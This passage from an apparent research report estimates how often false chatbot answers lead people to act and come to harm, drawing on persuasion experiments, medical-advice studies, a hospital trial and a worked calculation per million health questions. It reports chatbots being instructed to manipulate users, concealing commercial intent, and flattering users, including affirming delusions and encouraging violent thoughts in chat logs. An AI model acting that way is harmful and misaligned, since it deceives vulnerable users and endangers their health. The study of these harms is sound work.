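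Conversations of about seven minutes raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of £0.50 to £4, and the persuasive conversations led them to give an average of 8 pence more of it to the organisation behind the petition. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with that organisation instead of switching it to another charity. The effect was much weaker on a dull task in which each click raised 3 pence. Participants who had the persuasive conversations made about two more clicks on average, and this difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

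### Changing minds and prompting action

The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of conversation. If people signed because their attitudes had changed, the combinations that most increased support for a petition should also have produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Both figures are imprecise because each experiment compared so few conditions. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, so a moderate link is still possible.

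The results on information are stronger evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. In the first experiment, models instructed to focus on facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations and models with other instructions raised it by 0.07, but both raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second, presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. A model free to combine all the techniques, including helping people plan when and where to act and asking for increasingly firm commitments, raised it by 23.7 points.

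Support rose mainly among people who had not backed the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. This exploratory finding needs replication, but it would explain the low correlations. Supporters needed only a reason to act now, whereas a sceptic who was slightly persuaded might still not care enough to sign.

These correlations compare kinds of conversation, not individuals. Someone whose mind a chatbot has changed may well be more likely to act than someone who still disagrees. But researchers cannot predict how much action a chatbot will cause just from how much it changes beliefs.

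### Action without a new belief

The formula for expected harm multiplies the probability that a user newly believes a false answer by the probability that she then acts on it. This assumes that all the action comes from people with a new belief. If a conversation can also prompt people to act on what they already believed, the formula needs another term:

> P(acts because of a false answer) = P(newly believes) × P(acts, given new belief) + P(already believed) × rise in P(acts)

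Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people ask whether two drugs are safe together and a chatbot wrongly says yes. The answer convinces 20 of them, and six of those take both drugs as a result. Another 40 already thought the combination was safe, and the answer raises their chance of taking both from 50% to 60%, which adds four people. The answer has changed what ten people do, but the original formula counts only the six who were newly convinced.

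Nobody has measured this extra term for factual answers, and the petition experiments probably overestimate it. The models had instructions to obtain a signature, and people could sign right after the conversation. A chatbot that mistakenly calls two drugs safe doesn't urge anyone to take them. But a person who asks about two drugs is often about to take them and needs no urging. If she already suspects they are safe and wants confirmation first, the false answer removes her last reason to wait.

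The two probabilities must also be estimated from similar answers, because a dry factual reply might convince many people but lead few to act, while a warm, encouraging one might do the opposite.

### Real money and different kinds of decision

An overlapping team, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants talked by text with either a canvasser or the model, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

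When the researchers offered participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could detect no effect from either the model or the canvassers. Fading matters less when a single action can cause the harm. A patient can take two incompatible drugs within minutes of reading a false answer, but a false belief about diet does most of its damage if she keeps acting on it for months.

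Both teams studied political or charitable causes. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, found that the relation between belief and action varies by topic. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About two-thirds talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push them towards one side of a choice, and the rest read cards that also favoured one side. The model's effects relative to the cards were as follows.

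| Subject | Changed more people's minds? | Increased a commitment in principle? | Increased a commitment of money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Yes (signing a petition) | No (donating part of a bonus) |
| Finance | Yes | No (seeing an adviser) | Yes (staking a bonus on an investment) |
| Health | Yes, when told to manipulate | No (seeing an adviser) | No (giving up a bonus for a supplement) |

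"No" here means no statistically significant difference, so the researchers may have missed small effects. The supplements, funds and charities were also fictitious. Even so, the health result is a reason not to assume that a change of preference will lead to a purchase. The finance result suggests that people act more readily when they are already making the relevant decision, since participants had just chosen an investment strategy and only had to put money into it.

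#### Chatbots with no side to argue

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to those of everyday errors, which come from chatbots that nobody has told to persuade. Participants entered a real lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they gave £25.80 on average after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not significant.

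This null result doesn't rule out a modest effect, because the margin of error on the difference between chatbot advice and no advice is about £6 either way. In the transcripts, the chatbot affirmed what the user was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, which may explain why it had little influence. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but when it suggested an amount to a user, the average was £36.70. A chatbot that adapts to the user's plan will seldom change it, although it may make the user more likely to carry out a bad plan.

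Two further experiments suggest that a chatbot's advice influences people less when the chatbot does less to persuade them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots promoted sponsored products to shoppers. When the researchers labelled the products as sponsored and let the chatbot persuade openly, 55.5% of participants chose one, compared with 40.7% when the chatbot had to conceal its intent. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio and received a recommendation from an AI system. Participants who started 10 points further from the recommendation than others still ended about 9 points further away, and adding a written rationale made no detectable difference.

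### Advice that people ask for

People who bring their own problems to a chatbot may be more willing to act on its advice than participants in an experiment on petitions or pensions. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 UK adults, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of them said they had followed its advice. The rate was 62% for the most severe problems and above 60% for advice with large or hard-to-reverse consequences.

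These percentages do not measure how much the chatbot changed what people did. Some participants would have booked the appointment or updated their CV anyway, and the experiment had no group without a chatbot to show how many. In the control group, which talked to a chatbot about hobbies, 59.5% also reported following its advice. Participants may have misremembered what they did, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

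The advice was nearly always sound. The researchers used a filter to catch harmful replies, and on review they judged only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful. The filter replaced those messages before anyone saw them, so the experiment did not measure how often people follow bad advice. Participants were slightly more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that finding bad advice odd would do little to stop people from following it.

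At the follow-up, people who had discussed a problem had no better well-being than people who had discussed hobbies. So if three-quarters of the first group really did follow the advice, many of the steps they took were probably minor. People who often follow suggestions to go to bed earlier or talk to a manager may be less likely to follow a suggestion to stop taking a medicine.

### Where medical advice gets lost

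In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues studied higher-stakes decisions, though with hypothetical illnesses. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They asked participants to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

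The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that it named one in between 40% and 50% of cases.

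The table shows where the correct conditions dropped out.

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model answers from the full scenario | 91–99%, depending on the model |
| Model mentions it while talking to a user | 66–73% |
| User includes it in the final answer | Below 34.5% |

The first drop occurred partly because users left out relevant information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only part of it. In seven of those, the user supplied more later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care for one and to lie down in a dark room for the other.

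The later drop occurred because users could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. They discarded many of the suggestions but did little better than if they had discarded them at random. One user explained a choice by saying the AI had seemed "pretty confident".

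For the harm estimate, this means that some false suggestions never affect a decision, because users disregard them along with the true ones. The experiment also shows why the comparison with the counterfactual source matters. More than half of the chatbot users chose the wrong course of action, but the control group did so about as often. Using a chatbot therefore had no detectable net effect on the choice of action in this experiment.

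The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better on their own. Bean and colleagues doubt that this would necessarily help users, since a model's better medical knowledge does not make people describe their symptoms more fully. A newer chatbot that asks better questions might draw out fuller descriptions. Participants also only said what they would do in an imagined illness, and in older research behaviour changed only about half as much as intention. Someone with a real headache might be more careful, or too frightened to think clearly.

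### Records from a hospital

The trial closest to everyday consequences took place in a large public hospital in China. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments and followed more than 10,000 outpatient visits in the hospital's records. The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without caution 94.5% of the time.

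Treatment changed in the same direction. Among patients with the same doctor, offering a chatbot lowered the share who received any prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot. If the offer had no effect on the rest, dividing by 0.17 shows that using the chatbot lowered the share with a prescription by about 27 points and raised the share with a test by about 16 points. These effects are large for a conversation before an appointment, but they are estimates for patients who choose to use a chatbot when a hospital offers one.

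The changes occurred mainly with doctors who said they were open to patients' input. This suggests that some doctors adjust treatment to what a patient has read. Doctors are often a safeguard against a chatbot's mistakes, but those who are open to patients' input could let a false answer affect treatment.

The trial does not show that anyone acted on a false statement. The cautions may have been correct, and some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary. Chen, Li and colleagues found no evidence of worse short-term outcomes. Patients with access were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but that could be because they were healthier or because they had given up on the hospital.

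Stated intentions again predicted behavior poorly. In a survey, patients with chatbot access said they were less inclined to follow their doctor's advice, but records showed no material change in whether they bought the prescribed medicines or completed the tests.

### Traces in conversations and surveys

Chat logs can show how people act after ordinary use of a chatbot, but only if they come back and mention it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study found signs in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100, that a user had adopted or acted on a distorted belief about reality. In 0.018%, users appeared to have acted in ways that did not reflect their own values. For example, some had sent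 messages that Claude drafted and later regretted sending them.

The researchers consider these rates likely lower bounds, because a user who follows bad advice may never return to say so. The denominator is all conversations, including the roughly 40% about software development, so the rates are not the probability of acting on a false answer. In the most common pattern of distortion, Claude agreed with something the user already suspected, such as a plot by colleagues or the security services. Most of the distortion did not come from invented facts. Some of these users then took real-world action, which fits the idea that a chatbot can prompt action without creating a new belief, but there was no comparison group to show what they would have done on their own.

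Surveys include people who never tell the chatbot what they did. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Among people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider in that time. Gallup projects this to about 14 million adults. That total is hard to reconcile with the survey's finding that 25% of adults have ever used AI for health information, since 14% of that group would be about 9 million.

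Skipping a visit has real consequences, but the survey does not show whether the advice was wrong. Many of these people may have correctly learned that a cold needs no doctor. Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, so some people seem to act on answers they don't fully trust. This is another reason not to assume that people must firmly believe a claim before they act on it.

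Other users follow up with a professional, who could correct an error. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 58% of adults who had used AI for advice on their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health. Among all adults under 30, 21% had sought AI advice on their physical health and not followed up, about twice the share among older people. Cost and access seem to be part of the reason, since younger users were more likely to say they had turned to AI because they could not afford or find a provider. Without AI, those users might have had no advice.

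### Choosing a value

The studies have different gaps, as the table shows.

| Source | Evidence of action | Cost of the action | Was the advice false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues | Completed petitions, donations | Very low | Not tested |
| Luettgau and colleagues | People's own reports | Varied, probably low | Almost never |
| Bean and colleagues | Choices in imagined illnesses | None | Often |
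| Chen, Li and colleagues | Hospital records | Possibly high | Slanted, not shown to be false |
| Sharma and colleagues | Remarks in conversations | Unknown | Distorted, seldom invented |
| Raynes and Maese | People's own reports | Possibly high | Unknown |

None of these studies measures how often people do something with serious consequences in ordinary life because a chatbot told them something false. Researchers cannot ethically give patients dangerous answers at random, but chance variation in a chatbot's answers sometimes has the same effect, as with the two people who described a bleed around the brain and got opposite advice. If a developer could identify such pairs and, with users' consent, link them to pharmacy or hospital records, the comparison would be close to a randomised trial, provided the users had asked in nearly the same words. Otherwise, differences between the users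 could explain both the answer and the outcome.

Until someone does this, a defensible range for P(acted on, given newly believed) is 10–60%, with 30% as a middle value. The top is lower than the 75.6% of people who said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, because some may have exaggerated and others may have done the same thing anyway. The middle is close to the 27-point fall in prescriptions among patients who used the hospital's chatbot. That figure would be too low if many of those patients ignored the cautions, because the effect on the others must then have been larger. It would be too high for actions people take without a doctor's involvement. The bottom reflects the experiments on supplements, pensions and the lottery, in which advice barely changed what people did with their money.

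The right value depends mostly on what the user would have to do to act on the false answer. It is probably near the top of the range when the answer supports something she is already about to do, or when acting on it means staying at home. It is near the bottom, and perhaps below 10%, when she would have to spend money, break a habit or persuade a doctor. The range covers only people who newly adopt the false belief. An estimate needs a separate allowance for people who already held it, and so far only the experiments on petitions give any hint of its size.

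## Whether findings on public misinformation apply to private answers

The evidence linking false or misleading messages to illness comes from public messages: television broadcasts, village rumours and tweets about vaccines. Experiments with chatbots have measured belief and some kinds of action, but have rarely measured harm. An estimate of harm from chatbots therefore depends partly on *transfer* (whether an effect measured in one setting holds in another). Some differences between a false answer and a false post change how much a single false statement affects the person who reads it, while others change only the total harm across all readers.

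### A question from someone who wants to know

Facebook users come across headlines without looking for them, whereas a chatbot user has asked a question and wants the reply, often because she has a decision to make. She also tends to be unsure of the answer, and *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) cites research finding that people take more advice when they think they know little. Attention, need and uncertainty should all make a false statement more influential. The evidence is indirect, though, because none of these experiments gave the same falsehood to people who had asked about the subject and people who had not.

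Most questions people ask chatbots also matter less than the subjects misinformation researchers study. Researchers choose vaccines and elections because mistakes about them are serious, whereas a wrong answer about a film's release date does almost no harm. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that only about one in four ChatGPT queries seeks information. Applying the effect of vaccine stories to every chatbot error would therefore greatly overstate the harm. But a wrong answer to a patient who asks about two medicines can still be serious, so the difference in stakes disappears when an estimate treats each type of question separately.

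### Tailored answers from a trusted source

Someone who reads a news story about side effects has to work out what it means for her, whereas a language model's answer about the two medicines she takes applies to her directly. Tailoring an answer to the person should therefore mainly affect whether people act on it.

Conversations can change decisions. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Disclosing that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the choice did not weaken the effect. Human advisers with an incentive to persuade had less influence. Because the chatbot was promoting a product and human advice can also be tailored, the experiment does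 not isolate the effect of tailoring.

The evidence on the source's reputation is better. Many readers distrust the websites that publish fake news, but chatbots are usually right. Bailey and colleagues found that people moved their estimates 48% of the way towards an adviser whom researchers had described as good, and 32% of the way towards one described as poor. The adviser's actual accuracy did not independently predict how much advice people took, though the researchers could code accuracy for only 35% of the results. A good reputation therefore probably makes false answers more convincing as well as true ones. These figures suggest that it increases the effect by about half, which is substantial but would not make a small effect huge.

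### No audience

Other people can object to a false post, and fact-checkers can find it, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer. The lack of objections probably matters most for how long a false belief lasts. In the experiment with four invented COVID-19 stories, the effects on intentions had disappeared a week after the researchers corrected the stories, but a chatbot user may never receive a correction. But comments under a post can also support a falsehood, so a false statement is sometimes less convincing without an audience.

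A private answer also has little chance to spread or to bring a group together. Some of the Pakistani parents who refused the polio vaccine may have been under pressure from their neighbours, but a patient who privately receives a wrong answer about her medicines is under no such pressure to act on it. The estimates from Pakistan, Fox News and Italian Twitter include any group effects, so they probably overstate what the same falsehoods would do in private. None of those studies separated the group's influence from the message's, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

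### The same mistake in many conversations

If 1,000 people ask one chatbot the same question, many of them may get the same wrong answer, whereas mistakes made by 1,000 pharmacists will mostly differ.

Different models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. Part of the agreement is probably because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and people might choose those options too.

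Expected harm does not rise just because many users receive the same error. One error that reaches 1,000 users does as much harm on average as 1,000 equally serious errors that reach one user each, unless losses grow faster than the number of people involved, as they can with a contagious disease or a bank run. But shared errors spread the harm less evenly. A chatbot could answer nearly every question about medicines safely and still endanger everyone who asks about one particular pair of drugs. A developer who discovers a shared error can correct it for everyone at once.

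#### Errors without a common direction

Propaganda pushes its whole audience in the same direction. Chatbot errors are more scattered. For example, one answer may call a dangerous drug combination safe while another warns against a harmless one. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an election result or a vaccination rate, but not in injuries, because one patient's needless caution does not protect another who takes the wrong drugs.

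Some model errors do tend in the same direction. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. All three overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro puts more emphasis on a correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happened, two forecasters who independently picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of about 0.75.

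Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and found none. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are more skilled than most chatbot users.

### Checking an answer

A user who doubts an answer can ask again, ask another chatbot or search the web. This should reduce the harm, but probably less than one might expect. Yazan and colleagues cite a finding that 88% of conversational turns in information-seeking tasks contain a claim worth checking, more than anyone could check. They also cite research suggesting that people fail to check results that confirm what they already believe.

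A second chatbot may repeat the first one's mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Taking the majority answer of 15 models gave 84.3% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a user would not have known which one to believe.

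#### When searching makes things worse

Searching the web can even increase belief in a falsehood. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reports five experiments that tested this. Americans judged popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before answering. This made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading article true, a relative increase of 19%.

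In the second experiment, participants judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to "true". Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to "false". The overall effect was similar for articles that were three to six months old and for articles about COVID-19.

The fifth experiment recorded what Google showed people. Belief rose mainly among those whose searches returned low-quality websites. The researchers attribute this to *data voids*, subjects on which search engines find few reliable pages. Websites that publish a false story often copy one another and repeat distinctive phrases, so people who search for those phrases find what looks like independent confirmation.

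These experiments show that people who look something up can end up more convinced of a falsehood than people who do not. They apply less directly to checking a chatbot's mistake. A search may lead back to the same false story if the chatbot repeated it from the web, but it is more likely to expose the error if the chatbot made up the claim, because there is no network of websites to confirm it.

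Another experiment found that searching helped. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet. After searching, they rated the videos' content about a third of a standard deviation less credible. They had already found the videos hardly credible, so they may have been looking for reasons to reject them.

### Direction and strength of each difference

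The table compares a false chatbot answer with a false post on social media.

| Difference | Likely change in harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked | Increase, through belief and action | Indirect |
| The answer fits the user's situation | Increase, mainly through action | Weak, since no test isolates tailoring |
| The source is usually right | Increase, perhaps by half | Good, from experiments on advice |
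| Nobody else sees the answer to object | Increase, if false beliefs last longer | Weak |
| One error can reach many users | None on average, unless losses compound | Good on shared errors, none on harm |
| Errors have no common direction | Decrease for elections and vaccination rates, none for injuries | Mixed |
| Errors do not spread or bind a group | Decrease | Indirect, from natural experiments |
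| The user can ask again or check | Probably a small decrease | Mixed |
| Most questions carry low stakes | Decrease on average, none within a type of question | Mostly reasoning |

These changes cannot be combined into a single multiplier, because most have not been measured and their importance varies with the question. All four reasons to expect a larger effect apply to a question about mixing medicines, and neither the low average stakes of questions nor the lack of a common direction among errors protects the patient. A false answer to such a question probably influences its reader more than a false post would. In an election, scattered errors that voters receive in private probably do less damage than the same number of falsehoods from a coordinated campaign.

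### The sceptics' arguments applied to chatbots

Sceptics of misinformation harm point out that most people see little fake news and that many heavy consumers seek it out. Both points are weaker for chatbots, because ordinary users receive false answers to ordinary questions without seeking them out. Suppose someone asks one health question a week and 5% of the answers are unsafe, the lowest rate in the 2024 audit of common patient searches. That person would receive about 0.65 unsafe answers in three months. The average Facebook user saw about 0.04 flagged vaccine links in the first three months of 2021, roughly a sixteenth as many. The comparison is loose, since the Facebook figure covers a single subject and some of the audit's unsafe answers contained no false statement.

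The argument that people believe what they already want to believe is still strong where chatbots defer to their users. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, no chatbot openly challenged a participant's plans. Participants who found their adviser more agreeable also tended to find it less manipulative, whether the adviser was a chatbot or a person. Someone who wants to stop taking a medicine may therefore get agreement from a chatbot and mistake it for independent advice. The agreement does no harm if she would have stopped anyway, but it does if she was hesitating and it persuaded her to stop.

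The sceptics' complaint about weak evidence on behaviour applies to chatbots at least as much as to fake news.

### Advice as a closer comparison

Taking advice resembles using a chatbot more than reading fake news does. Someone has a question, receives an opinion from a source she has some reason to trust, and decides how far to follow it. Psychologists study this with the *judge–advisor* experiment. A participant, the "judge", estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities. She then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise her own. Researchers calculate how far she moved:

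> Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If she changes her estimate from 400 km to 480 km after the adviser says 600 km, the weight is 80 ÷ 200 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely.

Bailey and colleagues combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.39. When participants knew nothing about the adviser's quality, the weight was 0.35 for questions with a definite answer and 0.55 for uncertain or subjective ones, such as stock forecasts. If both estimates are equally good, the best weight is usually 0.5, so people tend to favour their own opinion too much. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants did this even though they received feedback after every judgement. This habit limits both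 the harm from false advice and the benefit of true advice.

People also seem to give some weight to their own judgement when the advice comes from AI. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports a forecasting game with 69 participants. In rounds with recommendations from two AI sources, participants gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecasts and divided the rest between the recommendations. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that found a strong preference for human advice among people who had to make the decision themselves. If chatbot users share this preference, they should be somewhat less likely to accept a chatbot's mistake than a human adviser's. But people who choose to ask a chatbot are probably more willing than most to trust one.

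#### From weights to probabilities

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* explains that an average weight can hide a mixture of strategies, so a weight of 0.39 does not mean that 39% of people believe the advice. The mixture affects the harm. Suppose users correctly think that a dose is 200 mg, and a chatbot says 1,000 mg. If everyone moves 39% of the way to the chatbot's figure, they all take about 510 mg, which might be harmless. If 39% adopt the chatbot's figure and the rest ignore it, the first group takes five times the right dose.

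The average is probably too low for many questions people ask chatbots. Participants in these experiments held on to estimates they had already given, but someone who asks a chatbot for a dose often has no figure of their own to weigh against the answer. Chatbot users also ask for advice, and fewer than 5% of the studies examined whether it mattered that advice was optional. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* adds that most of these studies do not involve advice in the ordinary sense of an opinion offered to help.

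Other features of the research make the average too high. Bailey and colleagues found signs of publication bias, and researchers usually record a weight of zero instead of a negative weight when someone moves away from the advice. Still, weights between about 0.3 and 0.55 are compatible with the range of 15–50% for the probability that a user newly believes a false answer. They are only a rough check, because they measure how far an estimate moved, not whether anyone formed a new belief.

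### Long conversations

The formula for expected harm treats each answer separately. That works for a question about a medicine, but in a long conversation one false statement can make the next one more likely. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusional episodes while using chatbots. Many of these users believed that the chatbot was sentient, or developed pseudoscientific theories with mystical themes. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

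To test whether the chatbots had only echoed the users or had also influenced them, the researchers built a statistical model that predicted each message from both sides' earlier messages. The model fitted the logs much better when it let the chatbots' messages affect the users' messages. Users influenced the chatbots strongly but briefly. The chatbots' influence on users was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was the larger of the two.

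The strongest influence over time was the chatbot's influence on itself. On average, its earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion and raised the odds for the user's next message by about half. A chatbot can therefore keep a delusion going by staying consistent with its own earlier mistakes, as well as by agreeing with the user.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on transcripts from 18 users and found that these chatbots still behave in ways typical of such conversations.

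The logs do not prove that the chatbots caused or worsened the delusions. Testing this by experiment would be unethical, so Mehta and colleagues relied on the order of the messages. A similar pattern could appear if a worsening illness led the user to write stranger messages, which then drew stranger replies. The labelling method may also have exaggerated the chatbots' influence. The language model that labelled each message also read the three before it, so it may have classed a user's brief reply as delusional because of what the chatbot had just written.

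The logs also can't be used to estimate how common such episodes are, because the researchers selected people who had experienced them. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations provides better evidence of frequency, but it did not track users across conversations. An estimate should count these episodes per user and separately from ordinary errors, because averaging over 20,000 messages would make even severe harm to one user look like a tiny loss per answer.

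## An estimate worked through with numbers

Health questions are the best place to try the formula, because researchers have studied them most and mistakes can injure people. For illustration, the calculation below takes one million health questions put to general-purpose chatbots and estimates how many people come to serious harm (a hospital stay, a lasting injury or death) by acting on a false answer. It leaves out long delusional conversations and minor harms such as needless worry. A dentist told Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, that some patients arrive expecting a lot of dental work because of what a chatbot said about a photo of their teeth.

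### One million health questions

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is dangerously false | 2% | 5% | 13% | 6.5 | Measured on 2024 models; the 2% is a guess |
| User newly believes it | 15% | 30% | 50% | 3.3 | Borrowed from experiments on other questions |
| Believer acts on it | 10% | 30% | 60% | 6 | Borrowed from experiments on other actions |
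| Person who acts comes to serious harm | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 10 | Guess |
| **Serious harms per million questions** | **0.3** | **22.5** | **390** | **1,300** | |

In the middle case, chatbots give 50,000 dangerously false answers. These convince 15,000 people, of whom 4,500 act on what they read and 22 or 23 are seriously harmed.

Only the error rates come from chatbots' answers to health questions. The 5% and 13% are the lowest and highest rates of unsafe answers that Draelos and colleagues found in late 2024, and some of those answers contained no false statement. The 2% is based on the assumption that newer models have improved. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* describes a 2026 study in which chatbots answered everyday health questions with nearly 76% accuracy. The remaining 24% is too high for this calculation, because many inaccurate answers couldn't hurt anyone. In the 2024 audit,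 unsafe answers were roughly a quarter as common as problematic ones. Applying that ratio to the 24% gives 6%, close to the middle value of 5%.

The figures for belief come mainly from puzzles and quiz questions, and the figures for action come from settings such as petitions, donations and one Chinese hospital. Surveys of trust can't replace these figures, because the surveys don't measure how often people accept a particular false answer. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults and found that 63% to 70% at least somewhat trusted chatbots' information on subjects such as health, elections and the law. In the Gallup survey by Raynes and Maese, 33% of Americans who had recently used AI for health information trusted it.

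Surveys of what people do after an AI answer are just as hard to use. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* reports that 81% of users in a Rock Health survey took some action after an AI health answer. But the most common action, which 42% took, was to search for more information, which makes harm less likely.

The severity figures are a guess. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a literature review, found no study that establishes how often wrong AI advice leads to complications, hospital stays or deaths. The figure closest to a measured value comes from a model that Bollenbacher and colleagues fitted to anti-vaccine tweets. It implies about one death for every 1,700 refusals of a COVID-19 vaccine, or 0.06%, and severe illness must have been more common than death. Refusing a vaccine during a pandemic is riskier than most things people do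 on a chatbot's advice, but far less risky than resting at home with an untreated pulmonary embolism.

The true severity could easily be below the range in the table, because most people recover after trying an unsuitable remedy or waiting a few days too long. If severity were 0.01%, the middle case would fall to about one serious harm per two million questions.

### Which factor matters most

Severity contributes most to the spread between the low and high cases. If we knew severity was exactly 0.5%, the range would narrow from 0.3–390 to 1.5–195, still a factor of 130. Belief contributes least, so another experiment on whether people believe chatbots would improve the estimate less than a study of what happens to people who act on false statements.

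The result would reach either end of the range only if all four factors were at their lowest or all four were at their highest. Suppose that each factor's range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, that the four errors are independent, and that each estimate is as likely to be double the true value as half of it. The product then has a 90% chance of lying between about 2 and 70 serious harms per million questions.

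The narrower range probably understates the uncertainty, because the errors are likely to be related. Many of the experiments measured belief and action within minutes, in people with little to lose. If this inflates the estimate of how often users believe false answers, it probably also inflates the estimate of how often they act on them.

The calculation also omits people who already held the false belief and acted on it only because a chatbot agreed with them.

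### Subtracting the counterfactual source

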